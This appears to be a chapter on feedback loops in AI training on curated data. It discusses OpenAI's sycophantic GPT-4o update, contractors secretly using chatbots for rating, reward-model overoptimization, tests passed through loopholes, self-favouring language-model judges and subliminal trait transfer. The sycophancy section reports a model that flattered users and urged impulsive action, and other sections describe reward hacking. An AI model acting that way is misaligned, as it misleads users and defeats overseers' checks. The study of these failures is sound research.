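OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

OpenAI trains such updates with SFT and then with RL, which combines several reward signals with different weights. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also changed how ChatGPT remembered earlier conversations and how OpenAI used newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

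This can happen easily, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the primary signal takes 2 points off a flattering answer and users' clicks add 3. If clicks have 30% of the weight, the answer loses 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.5 points. If they have 50%, it gains 0.5 points, and every training step pushes the model toward flattery instead of away from it.

The checks before release gave conflicting results. Offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared questions, generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but they talked about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour discourage it. The company released the model based on the users'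 reactions and later called that the wrong decision.

The A/B test could hardly have caught the problem, because it counted thumbs-up clicks, among other things, and the model had just been trained to earn them. Under the reweighting rule, average approval never falls, so a test of approval will look good whatever else has changed. The expert testers were the only people in the process who judged the model by a different standard. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on OpenAI's post, Willison (2025) thinks the biggest mistake was letting the company's tests overrule the expert testers.

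OpenAI watched early usage over the weekend. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to block launches over concerns about behaviour even when the metrics are good, and to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

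OpenAI is describing its own failure here, and it calls its diagnosis an early assessment. Several things changed at once, and OpenAI published no experiment that separates their effects, so the clicks probably contributed, but this has not been proven. It is also unclear how new the use of clicks was. Willison took this to be the first time they had influenced the model in this way, while OpenAI, in its first statement, described them as a normal part of how it shapes its models.

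### Raters who ask a chatbot

Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. He spoke to three contractors and obtained internal documents, one of which mentions projects with more than ten thousand workers. Two of the three said that people had been fired for this, and one shared what looked like a termination letter about the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors, told Cox that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI on a task.

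The rules also apply to the people who check other contractors' work. They may not use Grammarly or machine translation, and they may not use AI detectors, which the instructions call unreliable. Instead, they look for repetitive wording, frequent em dashes and suspiciously fast work, and they must not tell contractors which signs raised suspicion.

Nobody has published a count of the dismissals or an estimate of how much AI-written work gets through. One contractor thought "tons" had been caught, but that is little help in estimating how many had not. In a retraining loop, if a rater asks ChatGPT which of two ChatGPT answers is better, the model is selecting its own outputs, but the choice is recorded as a human's. If a writer pastes in a ChatGPT answer as a correction, self-generated data enters the training set labelled as fresh data.

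As calculated earlier, a lean of one word per round settles at a total of one word if staff write half the training set and nine words if they write a tenth. If staff secretly took 30% of their answers from the assistant, those totals would rise to 1.9 and 13 words. The increase is largest when a loop relies on a small amount of human data to stay stable.

Chatbot use is harder to detect in a rating from one to seven than in a pasted paragraph, which has a style somebody might recognise. Quality control can make the problem worse. For *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, the team that managed the annotators could exclude people who rarely agreed with the others, which is a sensible way to remove careless work. But the language models in *TaP* agreed with one another over 90% of the time, more than the human annotators did, and agreed with the humans about as often as the humans agreed among themselves.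 If several raters consult the same chatbot, such a rule will tend to keep them and remove an honest rater with an unusual opinion.

People can spoil the data without using AI. A fourth contractor told Cox that they sometimes chose at random or deliberately picked the worst answer, and doubted that it mattered among hundreds of raters. That may well be right, because if one rater in twenty always picks the worse answer and the others are right 82% of the time, overall accuracy drops only to 78%. Raters who consult the same chatbot could do more damage because it biases many ratings in the same direction.

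### An owner and a public who select in turn

Most human curation involves more than one group. The shop chooses which answers its assistant learns from, and customers then pick the answers they like from the new assistant. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) analyses what happens if this cycle repeats forever.

In each round, the model's owner selects among its outputs using the Bradley-Terry formula with a fixed reward. The next model learns to copy the selected outputs perfectly. The public, which has its own fixed reward, then selects among that model's outputs, and these choices join the dataset. The original human data stays in the dataset, but its share shrinks toward zero. Falahati and colleagues derive three outcomes, depending on how much the owner's and the public's favourite outputs overlap.

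| Favourites of owner and public | What survives in the long run |
|---|---|
| The same | Only those favourites, in their original proportions |
| Partly the same | Only the favourites they share |
| Entirely different | Among the owner's favourites, the ones the public likes best |

The shop's three answers to the returns question show how the last case can work. Suppose the shop keeps 60% of policy quotations, 60% of exchange offers and 20% of instant refunds, while customers approve of 20%, 50% and 60% respectively. Under the simple reweighting rule, each round multiplies the answers' relative weights by 0.12, 0.30 and 0.12. Exchange offers rise from 25% of answers to 84% in three rounds. Customers like refunds best, but they mostly get exchange offers, which they like better than the shop's other preferred answer, quoting the policy.

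The owner has more power under the theorem than under this rule. If the shop kept 55% of refunds, the multiplier for refunds would be 0.33, and they would eventually dominate even though the shop still preferred the other two. Under the theorem, refunds would still disappear. This seems to be because, in the theorem's setup, the model trains directly on the owner's selection, while the public's choices only join the pool of data. If both selections carried equal weight, their order would hardly matter.

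The main result is an impossibility theorem. Whenever the two sides have different favourites, no loop of this kind can satisfy all of these conditions:

- outputs that only the owner favours and outputs that only the public favours both survive
- swapping the two sides' preferences would leave the result unchanged
- the result doesn't depend on what the first model produced

Under the reweighting rule, outputs survive together only if selection favours them equally, and they then keep their original ratio. Any variety that survives therefore depends on the proportions in the first model's output, and the only way to remove that dependence is to let a single output replace all the others.

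Falahati and colleagues tested the theory on points in a plane and on GPT-2. In the GPT-2 tests, the owner and the public each preferred sentences of a certain length, sometimes different ones. When both wanted exactly four words, the model learned to write four-word sentences within ten rounds. The other length experiments are harder to interpret because the setup description and the results caption give different preferred lengths.

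The order of events resembles practice fairly well, since companies filter first and users react afterwards, but much of the rest does not. Real users disagree with one another and change their tastes, partly in response to the models. Falahati and colleagues list both points as limitations. A company can also stop the process by returning to an earlier model, as OpenAI did when it restored the old GPT-4o within days. The theorem also doesn't cover teams that limit how far selection can go by keeping fresh human data at a constant share.

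### When more selection makes a model worse

Ferbach and colleagues proved that repeated selection raises a single model's average reward. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) shows that this result can fail when models learn from each other.

Suppose the shop's raters pick warm answers, which also happen to be short. Each round of selection makes the answers one unit warmer and one unit shorter. Another company's model rewrites the answers for a shared help page, and the shop trains its next assistant on selected rewrites. The rewrites always have a standard length and tone, except that they are two units colder for every unit the original was too short.

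After the first round, the shop's assistant is one unit warmer. In the second round, the rewrites are two units colder and selection adds back one unit of warmth, so the assistant ends up one unit colder than it would have been without selection. It stays at that level, and selection twice as strong would make it two units colder.

Zhang and colleagues treat the general case. Two models train each round on a mixture of real, generated and human-selected data, and some of the generated and selected data comes from the other model. If both use enough real data, the pair settles at a stable point. The researchers then calculate how slightly increasing one model's share of selected data changes each model's average reward. More selection is sure to help only if it pushes the model almost directly towards higher reward and the exchange between the models doesn't distort that push too much.

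In their own numerical example, which has a text model and an image model, selection that should raise the text model's reward by one unit instead lowers it by half a unit at the balance point. But with the numbers they chose, some deviations from that point grow by a factor of 1.64 in each full exchange between the models, so repeated training would never settle there. The reversal doesn't depend on this instability, since the shop example is stable.

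In an experiment with small photographs, Zhang and colleagues trained two image generators for 54 rounds, selecting one model's images for warm colours and the other's for cool ones. They then added 2,000 selected images per round to the 8,000 images the warm model already trained on. This raised the warm model's reward when at most 30% of its generated data came from the cool model, but lowered it in a setting where that share was larger. The extra images also reduced the share of real images in the training set from 50% to 40%, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adding selected images.

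Another experiment paired two small Qwen2.5 language models, one that summarised long articles and one that paraphrased short texts. Each trained only on material from the other's domain. Their scores on their own tasks barely moved, but their behaviour on the other kind of text changed. A team that tested only its own task would have missed the change, much as OpenAI missed a trait that none of its tests measured.

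The setting is broadly realistic, because companies do train on other models' outputs and have different aims. Zhang and colleagues mention news organisations that have different political audiences and use AI to draft and summarise coverage of the same events, but they don't measure how strongly such models affect one another. The proofs also assume a simple training problem with a single best solution, which large neural networks don't have. The researchers describe their experiments as stress tests, and some of the generated pictures ended up almost a single colour.

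They suggest estimating the effect with small changes before making large ones. The shop could raise the share of selected answers slightly and see how the assistant responds. It should test the assistant again after two or three more rounds, since the first round looked like a success in the example above.

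## Tests, reward models and language models as curators

Paying raters to judge all 200,000 of last month's answers would cost the shop about $110,000. Software could judge them overnight for far less. The team could run the assistant's actions in a copy of the ordering system, train a reward model on past staff choices, use a language model to judge the answers, or compute a simple statistic for each answer, such as how repetitive it is.

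| Curator | Input | Output | Main cost | Characteristic error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and proof checkers | A program, an action or a formal proof | Pass or fail | Writing the tests | Passing work that satisfies the test but not its purpose |
| Reward model | A prompt and an answer | A score | Human comparisons to train it | High scores for odd answers unlike its training data |
| Language-model judge | A prompt, one or more answers, written criteria | A verdict, often with reasons | Tokens read and written for every verdict | Favouring text like its own |
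| Statistical filter | The text, sometimes with token probabilities | A score | Milliseconds, or one pass through a model | Ignoring whether the answer is true |

The table is ordered roughly from most to least independent of the assistant. Running a program gives the same result whoever wrote it. A reward model reflects human judgments but often starts from the same pre-trained model as the assistant. A language model judge may be the assistant itself, and some statistical filters use the assistant's token probabilities. Filters that use only the text are an exception to this order because they need no model.

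### Loopholes in a test

Tests cover only some of what a program should do, so wrong programs can pass. Suppose the assistant writes 10,000 scripts for a difficult kind of refund, and 1% of them are correct. The tests pass 95% of the correct scripts (the rest time out) and 2% of the wrong ones. The next training set then contains 95 correct scripts and 198 wrong ones. Only 32% of it is correct, although the tests classified 98% of the original scripts correctly.

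More rounds remove a curator's random mistakes but preserve its systematic ones, so the result of the next round depends on why the wrong scripts passed. If the tests draw random orders that happened to miss the bug, similar scripts again have a 2% chance of passing, and a model that copies the training set perfectly produces a second set that is 96% correct. If the wrong scripts passed through a loophole, such as always refunding $20 when every test order costs $20, similar scripts pass every time and the correct share slips to 31%.

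Proof checkers leave few loopholes inside a proof. The weak point is the theorem statement, which somebody has to translate from ordinary mathematics into the checker's formal language. If the translation leaves out a requirement, the model can pass the check by proving an easier theorem.

### How good a checker has to be

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out when an imperfect curator is good enough. A share p of the generated answers is wrong, and the curator keeps a share φ of the correct answers and ψ of the wrong ones. In their theory, a simple classifier chooses between two labels and trains on unlimited generated data. The result depends on whether p is below the breakdown point

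```
p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)
```

With unlimited data, the new classifier learns whichever answer is more common in the kept set. Correct answers outnumber wrong ones when (1 − p)·φ > p·ψ, which rearranges to p < p*. The classifier is therefore as good as any could be when p is below the threshold p*, and learns the opposite of the truth when p is above it.

Without selection, p* is 0.5. A curator that keeps 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones raises it to 0.75, which is high enough to make a generator that is wrong 70% of the time usable. The kept set would then be 56% correct, and so would the answers of a language model that copies the proportions in its training data. Such a model would need more rounds to improve further, but any curator that keeps a larger share of correct answers than of wrong ones (φ > ψ) helps it.

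φ and ψ depend on more than the curator's accuracy. Suppose the assistant decides whether customers qualify for a refund and is wrong in 30% of cases. A checker decides each case itself and keeps the assistant's answers that match its own.

| Checker | Its own error rate | Correct answers in the kept set |
|---|---|---|
| Errors independent of the assistant's | 20% | 90% |
| Errors independent of the assistant's | 30% | 84% |
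| Wrong only in cases the assistant also gets wrong | 20% | 78% |
| Exact copy of the assistant | 30% | 70% |

A less accurate checker with independent errors beats a more accurate one that shares the assistant's mistakes.

To test the theory, Feng and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to compute eigenvalues, numbers that characterise a matrix. About 80% of its answers were off by more than 1%. A new model trained on 10 million of these unchecked answers did worse than the first. Training only on the accurate answers nearly doubled accuracy. The new model began to beat the old one at a p* of about 0.65, which corresponds to a checker that keeps every accurate answer and 54% of the inaccurate ones.

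In their second experiment, Feng and colleagues had Llama 2 write summaries of news articles and tried several ways of choosing which to train on. Letting Llama 3, the better summariser, choose worked about as well as choosing at random, while letting Llama 2 choose its own worked better. The researchers kept the summaries to which Llama 3 gave the highest probability, which measures resemblance to Llama 3's writing more than quality. Llama 2's choices also came from many articles it had not trained on, so they added new text. Feng and colleagues suggest estimating p* before training, because a stronger model isn't automatically a better curator.

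### Early gains and the checker's own beliefs

A biased checker can still be accurate enough to help at first. Suppose good answers average 120 words and the assistant's average 128. A checker whose estimate of the typical length is 110 words accepts only answers near that length. Assume that each new model exactly matches the average length of the accepted answers, and that the standard deviation of its answer lengths is always 30 words.

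| Round | Average length, checker accepts 80–140 words | Average length, checker accepts 50–170 words |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 128 | 128 |
| 1 | 115.1 | 123.5 |
| 2 | 111.5 | 120.3 |
| 3 | 110.4 | 117.9 |
| 5 | 110.0 | 114.7 |
| 10 | 110.0 | 111.3 |

The strict checker improves the average in the first round, then makes it worse than it was at the start. The lenient checker brings the average almost exactly to 120 after two rounds, but with more rounds this average would also approach 110.

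Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, prove the general version for linear regression. Filtering at first reduces the random error that the model inherited from its small real dataset. Over many rounds, the model converges on what they call the verifier's "knowledge center", provided the number of accepted samples keeps growing. This center matches the true parameters if the verifier is unbiased. A stricter verifier speeds up convergence but doesn't change where the model converges.

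They also trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and retrained it for 40 rounds on its own images. In each round, a checker network, trained to tell real digits from generated ones, picked the most realistic 10%. Image error, measured by a standard score called FID, fell quickly and then levelled off, reaching 21.2 at best. A generator trained on 60,000 real images scored 17.6. The good result required a checker trained on all 60,000 images, so much of the information missing from the 500 digits entered through its selections. Checkers trained on fewer images led to an early plateau or made the generator worse.

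In a third test, a small language model summarised news for 15 rounds, and the researchers kept the 12.5% of summaries closest to human-written ones. Scores rose and then levelled off, even though the selection used the reference summaries. Without selection, scores stayed near their starting point, as expected from the earlier argument about copying.

### Why some randomness helps

A checker can only choose from what the assistant writes. Suppose the assistant's delivery quotes are $20 too high on average, and a checker accepts quotes within $15 of the right price. If the quotes have a standard deviation of $5, 16% pass, and these are still $12.40 too high on average because most only just qualify. With a standard deviation of $30, 31% pass, and these are only $1.60 too high on average.

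Sheen and Zhou analyse this effect in linear regression. When the tolerance is small compared with the random variation, the squared error inherited from the old model shrinks with the fourth power of their ratio, so halving the tolerance cuts it to a sixteenth. But a tighter tolerance or too much variation leaves fewer examples. When training updates only some of the weights, as many methods do to save computing resources, errors in the frozen weights persist. The overall error can then fall and later rise as the check gets stricter. If training updates all the weights and the check is tight enough, repeated rounds shrink the original error geometrically.

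Their checker measures errors exactly, so the analysis leaves out the bias that dominates Yi and colleagues' long-run result. A team with a good test can risk sampling more varied answers, but there is less reason to expect stricter filtering to help when the test is biased.

### Reward models pushed too far

A reward model is trained on comparisons between ordinary answers. Strong selection picks the answer with the highest score, which may be unlike anything the human raters saw.

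Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the result in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used one large reward model as a stand-in for human judgment and trained smaller reward models on its verdicts. They then selected answers with the small models and scored them with the large one. For best-of-n selection, the large model's score followed the curve

```
true score = d · (α − β·d),   where d = √KL(new‖old)
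```

Here α measures how useful the small model's scores are at first, and β measures how fast they become misleading. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls, while the small model's score keeps rising.

A retraining loop can reach that peak without any single round looking extreme, because ten rounds of best-of-four select as strongly as picking the best of about a million samples once. With α = 1, β = 0.2 and perfect copying, the true score changes as follows.

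| Rounds of best-of-four | True score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 1.01 |
| 20 | −0.18 |

The table's two constants are invented, and Gao and colleagues fitted the curve to single rounds of selection, so the table illustrates the mechanism but doesn't predict when answers would start to get worse in a real loop. Larger reward models trained on more comparisons did better in their experiments. Teams can also retrain the reward model each round on new human comparisons of the latest model's answers, as Meta did for Llama 3, so that raters see the odd answers the previous reward model scored highly.

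### When a model judges itself

Language-model judges are cheap enough to run on every candidate example. If each verdict takes about 1,500 tokens, 200,000 verdicts take 300 million tokens, which cost $300 at $1 per million. On ordinary comparisons, they can also match human judges. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) reported in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that GPT-4 agreed with human experts in 85% of comparisons without a tie, while the experts agreed with one another in 81%.

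Letting the assistant judge its own answers takes the fewest resources. This works only if it recognises good answers better than it writes them, a difference known as the generation-verification gap. Researchers measure the gap as the improvement from filtering a model's answers by its own judgements. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports the relative size of the gap for models of different sizes on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

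| Qwen-1.5 model | Verdict chosen directly | Score given after written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | −1.6% | 0.0% |
| 1.8 billion | 2.4% | 1.0% |
| 7 billion | 7.5% | 1.8% |
| 14 billion | −6.1% | 1.7% |
| 72 billion | 4.6% | 2.5% |

The smallest model gained nothing from judging its own outputs. For the 14-billion-parameter model, selecting by direct verdicts was worse than not selecting at all, while selecting by scores given after reasoning helped a little. A team therefore can't assume that a larger model will judge its own outputs reliably.

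A model's own probabilities can be an even worse guide. When Feng and colleagues had their eigenvalue model propose 50 answers per problem, at least one was accurate for 60.4% of the problems. Picking the answer with the highest probability gave an accurate one for only 19.2%, slightly worse than having the model write a single answer.

Even a real gap closes as training continues. Suppose the assistant is right 60% of the time on all questions, but can recognise its mistakes on only half of the questions. After it trains on the answers it approves, accuracy approaches 100% on that half and stays at 60% on the other, or 80% overall. It can't recognise the remaining mistakes, so further rounds don't correct them. This would explain why *R-Zero*, the system that used majority answers as labels, made most of its gain in the first of three rounds.

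Judges may also favour their own writing. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10 percentage points higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a rate about 25 points higher. GPT-3.5 showed no such preference, and the researchers thought their data too limited to prove a bias, since a model's answers might be better by the standards it applies. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found evidence that self-recognition is a possible cause in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. When they fine-tuned models to recognise their own text, the models that became better at it also preferred that text more strongly. *Preference Leakage* (2025) reports that judges show a similar preference for models trained on their outputs.

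Even a small preference of this kind compounds over repeated rounds of training, as the customers' mild preference for flattery did. A judge from another model family helps only to the extent that its family was trained on different text.

### Traits that content filters miss

All these curators examine what an answer contains, but Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed in *Subliminal Learning* that a model can pass on a trait through text unrelated to it. They instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only the outputs that consisted entirely of numbers in the expected format, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on them. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal in 12% of its answers before this training and in more than 60% afterwards.

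The effect largely disappeared when the two models came from different base models, which suggests that the numbers carried no hidden message that any reader could decode. A short calculation shows why a shared starting point matters. Suppose the teacher differs from the original model by a small change in weights, δ. For the prompts in the training data, let the matrix J describe how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ by Jδ. A student that starts from the original weights and takes one small step towards those outputs, by reducing the squared difference, moves by

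```
step = η · JᵀJ · δ
δ · step = η · |Jδ|² ≥ 0
```

where η is the step size. The student never moves away from the teacher's change, whatever the prompts are about. Cloud and colleagues prove a similar result for a single small step. It doesn't say how large the effect will be in a full training run.

A retraining loop meets the main condition for transfer by design, since each model starts from the same original or from its predecessor. If the assistant has become too flattering, removing every flattering answer from its training data may not stop the next model from inheriting the tendency, because even answers about parcel sizes could pass some of it on. Transfer doesn't necessarily make a trait stronger, though. In Roe and colleagues' experiments, planted traits mostly persisted or faded when models trained on unselected answers.

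### Filters for surprise and repetition

Statistical filters are meant to preserve variety, and two recent studies seem to disagree about which statistic to use. In *Learning by Surprise*, Gambetta, Gezici and colleagues (2026) recommend keeping the documents that the current model predicts least well. They ran Llama 2 and three other models through ten rounds with a pool of 15,000 human-written documents and a growing number of generated ones. In each round, the filter kept the 1,000 documents with the highest perplexity.

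When Llama 2 trained only on its own text, sampled at a temperature of 0.6, its accuracy on a common-sense test fell by about 23%. With the filter, accuracy ended slightly higher than with randomly chosen human documents, and the model's predictions stayed less concentrated on a few tokens.

Without labels showing who had written each document, the filter selected almost entirely human writing. By the last round, generated text made up about 40% of the pool but only 3% of the selection. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from finding the human documents. But surprise also matters within generated text. In a separate one-round test using only generated text, the most surprising tenth did less harm than the least surprising tenth.

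Mitchell (2026), in *No Model Required*, removed the human text. Llama 3.1 wrote 80 long documents per generation, trained on half of them and continued for six generations. One version kept the half with the highest entropy in the model's token predictions, a measure closely related to surprise. Another used a statistic computed from the text alone:

```
H = n · log₂ n / (Λ_1 + Λ_2 + … + Λ_n)
```

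Here n is the number of words, and Λ_i is the length of the shortest phrase starting at word i that has not appeared earlier. In "the shop is open the shop is closed", the first four words are all new, so Λ_i is 1 for each. At the second "the", the shortest new phrase is "the shop is closed", so Λ_i is 4. The eight lengths add up to 14, which gives 24/14, or 1.7 bits per word. Eight different words would give 3 bits per word.

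| Sixth generation, compared with random selection | Filter on model entropy | Filter on text entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Different three-word phrases | +7% | +42% |
| Vocabulary | +4% | +30% |
| Repeated four-word phrases | −3% | −19% |

None of the changes in the model-entropy column was statistically significant. Mitchell found that this was because the standard deviation of the scores fell from 2.17 to 0.13 after one round of fine-tuning. The documents were then almost tied, so the filter chose nearly at random. The perplexity scores used in the other study also narrowed sharply in Mitchell's experiment. The other study had a large supply of human documents that kept the scores apart, which probably explains most of the disagreement between the two studies.

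Text-based filters that target repetition don't all work. Ranking documents by how much a standard compression program could shrink them gave a 17% gain in phrases, but ranking them by their share of repeated four-word phrases gave none. Mitchell also cites an earlier experiment in which a filter for grammatical acceptability made variety fall faster because it discarded unusual writing.

The text-entropy filter takes under 10 milliseconds per document. Filtering by perplexity requires the model to reread the whole pool every round, which came to about 220,000 readings over Gambetta and colleagues' experiment. But common-sense scores fell from 73% to about 65% with or without a filter. The main experiment also ran only one chain of models for each method. The significance tests compare documents within those chains, so they don't measure how much the results would vary if the chains were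 run again, although a smaller Llama model gave a similar ranking.

### Choosing the next questions

A curator can also select questions. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* that training a model on exercises it wrote itself can widen the differences between its skills. After training on accumulated synthetic mathematics questions, Llama 3 got better at problems about money and data, which it already handled well, and worse at algebra and scheduling.

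Their system, KITE, tries to reverse this. A language model first tags each training question with the skills it needs. A statistical method from educational testing then estimates which skills the model lacks. It treats a correct answer as a sign that the model has every skill the question requires, while allowing for lucky guesses and slips. The model writes new questions about its weak skills, with extra randomness that favours less likely wording.

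KITE then samples several answers to each new question and measures how much they differ in meaning, giving more weight to answers to which the model assigns higher probability. It keeps questions whose answers differ by a moderate amount. If all the answers agree, the question is probably too easy or the model is confidently wrong, and if they differ widely, the question may be too hard for the model.

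Five models were each trained with KITE for five rounds, restarting from the original model each time. All five then averaged 0.7 to 1.0 percentage points higher on four reasoning tests than they did after training on the initial human data alone. Llama 3 scored 43.5% before any training, 44.6% after training on the human data and 45.2% with KITE. Without KITE's search for weak skills, it scored 43.2%, lower than before any training.

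A much stronger model, GPT-5-mini, checked and standardised the answers in every version, so the loop wasn't closed. Luo and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their claim to the choice of questions. The comparison supports that claim, because simpler ways of generating questions used the same answer checker and led to lower scores than human data. The gains are modest, though, and they shrank over time in a nine-round run.

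### Filtering the same corpus again

If one round of filtering produces a better model, that model might also be better at filtering. In *If It's Nice, Do It Twice*, Young proposes filtering pre-training data repeatedly in this way. A team would train a model on a corpus, have it delete documents that break a written set of principles, train a new model on what remains and repeat. The paper reports no experiments, and nobody has yet tested the proposal.

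Young proves that the process must stop, because each pass can only remove documents and a finite corpus can't shrink forever. At the end, the model would keep every document it was trained on. A model that keeps everything from the start meets this condition immediately, and so does an empty corpus. The proof therefore guarantees that the model and data are consistent with each other, which Young distinguishes from agreement with human values.

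A second result is that if every pass removes a share p of the remaining harmful documents, a share (1 − p)^n of the original number is left after n passes. This assumes that the model keeps finding the same share, but it will find the easy cases first. A model that never sees harmful text might also become worse at recognising it. A third result limits how much useful material the filter can remove. This limit can't hold for every filter, though the paper claims it does. If a filter deleted only harmless, useful documents, the formula would give a loss of zero.

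The more practical part of the proposal is to have people audit the final corpus, because documents are easier to inspect than weights. If reviewers read 300 randomly chosen documents and find nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% are bad. They could still miss documents that are dangerous only in combination, and the owl experiment shows that they could approve a list of numbers that changes a model's behaviour.

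### Dividing the work between people and machines

No curator in this comparison is both cheap and dependable on work that is hard to check.

| Curator | Cost and scale for the shop | Consistency | Independence from the assistant | Work that is hard to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert staff | $700,000 to correct every answer | Good on facts, moderate on overall quality | High | Best, given enough time |
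| Paid raters | $110,000 for quick judgments | Moderate | High unless they consult chatbots | Poor when rushed |
| Tests | Expensive to build, then almost unlimited | Very high | High | Only the parts that somebody can turn into a test |
| Reward models | Cheap after training | Very high | Moderate | Poor on unfamiliar answers |
| Language-model judges | A few hundred dollars | High, including shared mistakes | Low to moderate | May approve plausible errors |
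| Statistical filters | Close to free, or one pass through a model | Very high | High if text-only, none if based on the assistant's probabilities | No help |

This suggests having models review all the data and people check the models' judgments. Llama 3's developers divided the work similarly between a reward model and annotators. The GPT-4o update shows why people also need the authority to overrule good scores.

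An audit should include rejected answers as well as accepted ones. Suppose a language-model judge keeps half of the shop's 200,000 answers. Staff check 300 of the kept answers and find 20% wrong, then check 300 rejected ones and find 60% wrong. Applied to all 200,000 answers, these rates imply that the judge kept 80,000 of 120,000 correct answers and 20,000 of 80,000 wrong ones. So φ is 67%, ψ is 25%, and the breakdown point is 73%, well above the assistant's error rate of 40%.

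At six minutes per answer, the audit takes 60 hours, compared with 20,000 for checking everything. The staff should repeat it every few rounds, because both rates can change as the assistant learns to produce answers the judge accepts. They should also check returns, vouchers and other subjects separately. A judge that is excellent on most questions but uses an outdated returns period of 30 days will reject the correct answer every time, and an overall average could hide this.

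## How feedback loops form in deployed systems and how they are broken

An audit of the curator checks only one part of the loop. A trait can also grow because the model exaggerates what it learns, because the team reuses the same answers in several kinds of training, or because customers start to write like the assistant. To test the whole loop, the team can measure how much one extra unit of a trait in this round's training data adds to the next round's, which we'll call the loop factor. If it is above 1, an increase in the trait gets larger with each round.

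Suppose a scoring model rates the flattery in the shop's training data at 20 out of 100. At a loop factor of 0.8, the score falls to about 7 after five rounds. At 1.2, it rises to about 50. These factors are illustrations. The team has to measure the real one, which will differ between traits and must drop as a score approaches 100.

To measure this factor, the team could train two copies of the assistant on the same data, but give one copy extra flattering examples that raise the average score from 20 to 30. Both copies then answer the same questions, and the team samples and selects as usual. The factor is the difference between the two resulting training sets' average scores divided by the original difference of 10 points, so a difference of 12 gives a factor of 1.2 and a difference of 8 gives 0.8.

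The second copy is necessary because something other than a feedback loop can make a trait rise for months. In the left-hand column below, the loop factor is only 0.8, but a reward for warm answers adds 8 points of flattery every round.

| Round | Factor 0.8, plus 8 points from a reward | Factor 1.2, no reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 24 | 24 |
| 2 | 27 | 29 |
| 3 | 30 | 35 |
| 5 | 33 | 50 |

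The columns are hard to tell apart for the first two or three rounds, but the cases they show need different remedies. With the reward, flattery levels off at 40 and fades once the team removes the reward. At a factor of 1.2, there is no reward to remove, and flattery keeps growing until the team changes the data or how it selects the data.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) traces how a verbal habit spread through several versions of ChatGPT. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times and asked for both to be included in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The frequency did not look especially alarming at the time.

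With GPT-5.4, users and employees noticed a bigger rise. One answer collected in Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) contains the phrase "because ovens are filthy little goblins". This time, OpenAI connected the habit to the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT. The system prompt for the "Nerdy" personality asked for a playful, enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all goblin mentions, so its responses averaged about 78 times as many goblin mentions as other ChatGPT responses.

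OpenAI then used Codex, its coding tool, to compare answers the model had written during RL that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

That explained the goblins in Nerdy answers, but they had also appeared in other answers. OpenAI tracked how often the words appeared over the course of training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. The reward applied only with the prompt, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without it. A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data also found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons appeared suspiciously often too, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

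According to OpenAI, the loop began with a reward that favoured playful answers. Some of those answers mentioned creatures, so the model learned to mention creatures more often. Some of the model's answers then went into SFT data, which made it still more likely to mention them.

In mid-March, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward and filtered examples containing creature words from its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then. It never offered the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. Employees noticed as soon as they tested it in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to Codex as a stopgap. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reprints the instruction, which bans mentions of goblins, pigeons and all other creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the user's query.

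PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* calls the instruction a band-aid that doesn't fix the root cause. That criticism is fair for GPT-5.5, because an instruction doesn't change the model's weights. For later models, OpenAI's changes to the reward and the data address the cause it identified.

### What OpenAI measured and what it inferred

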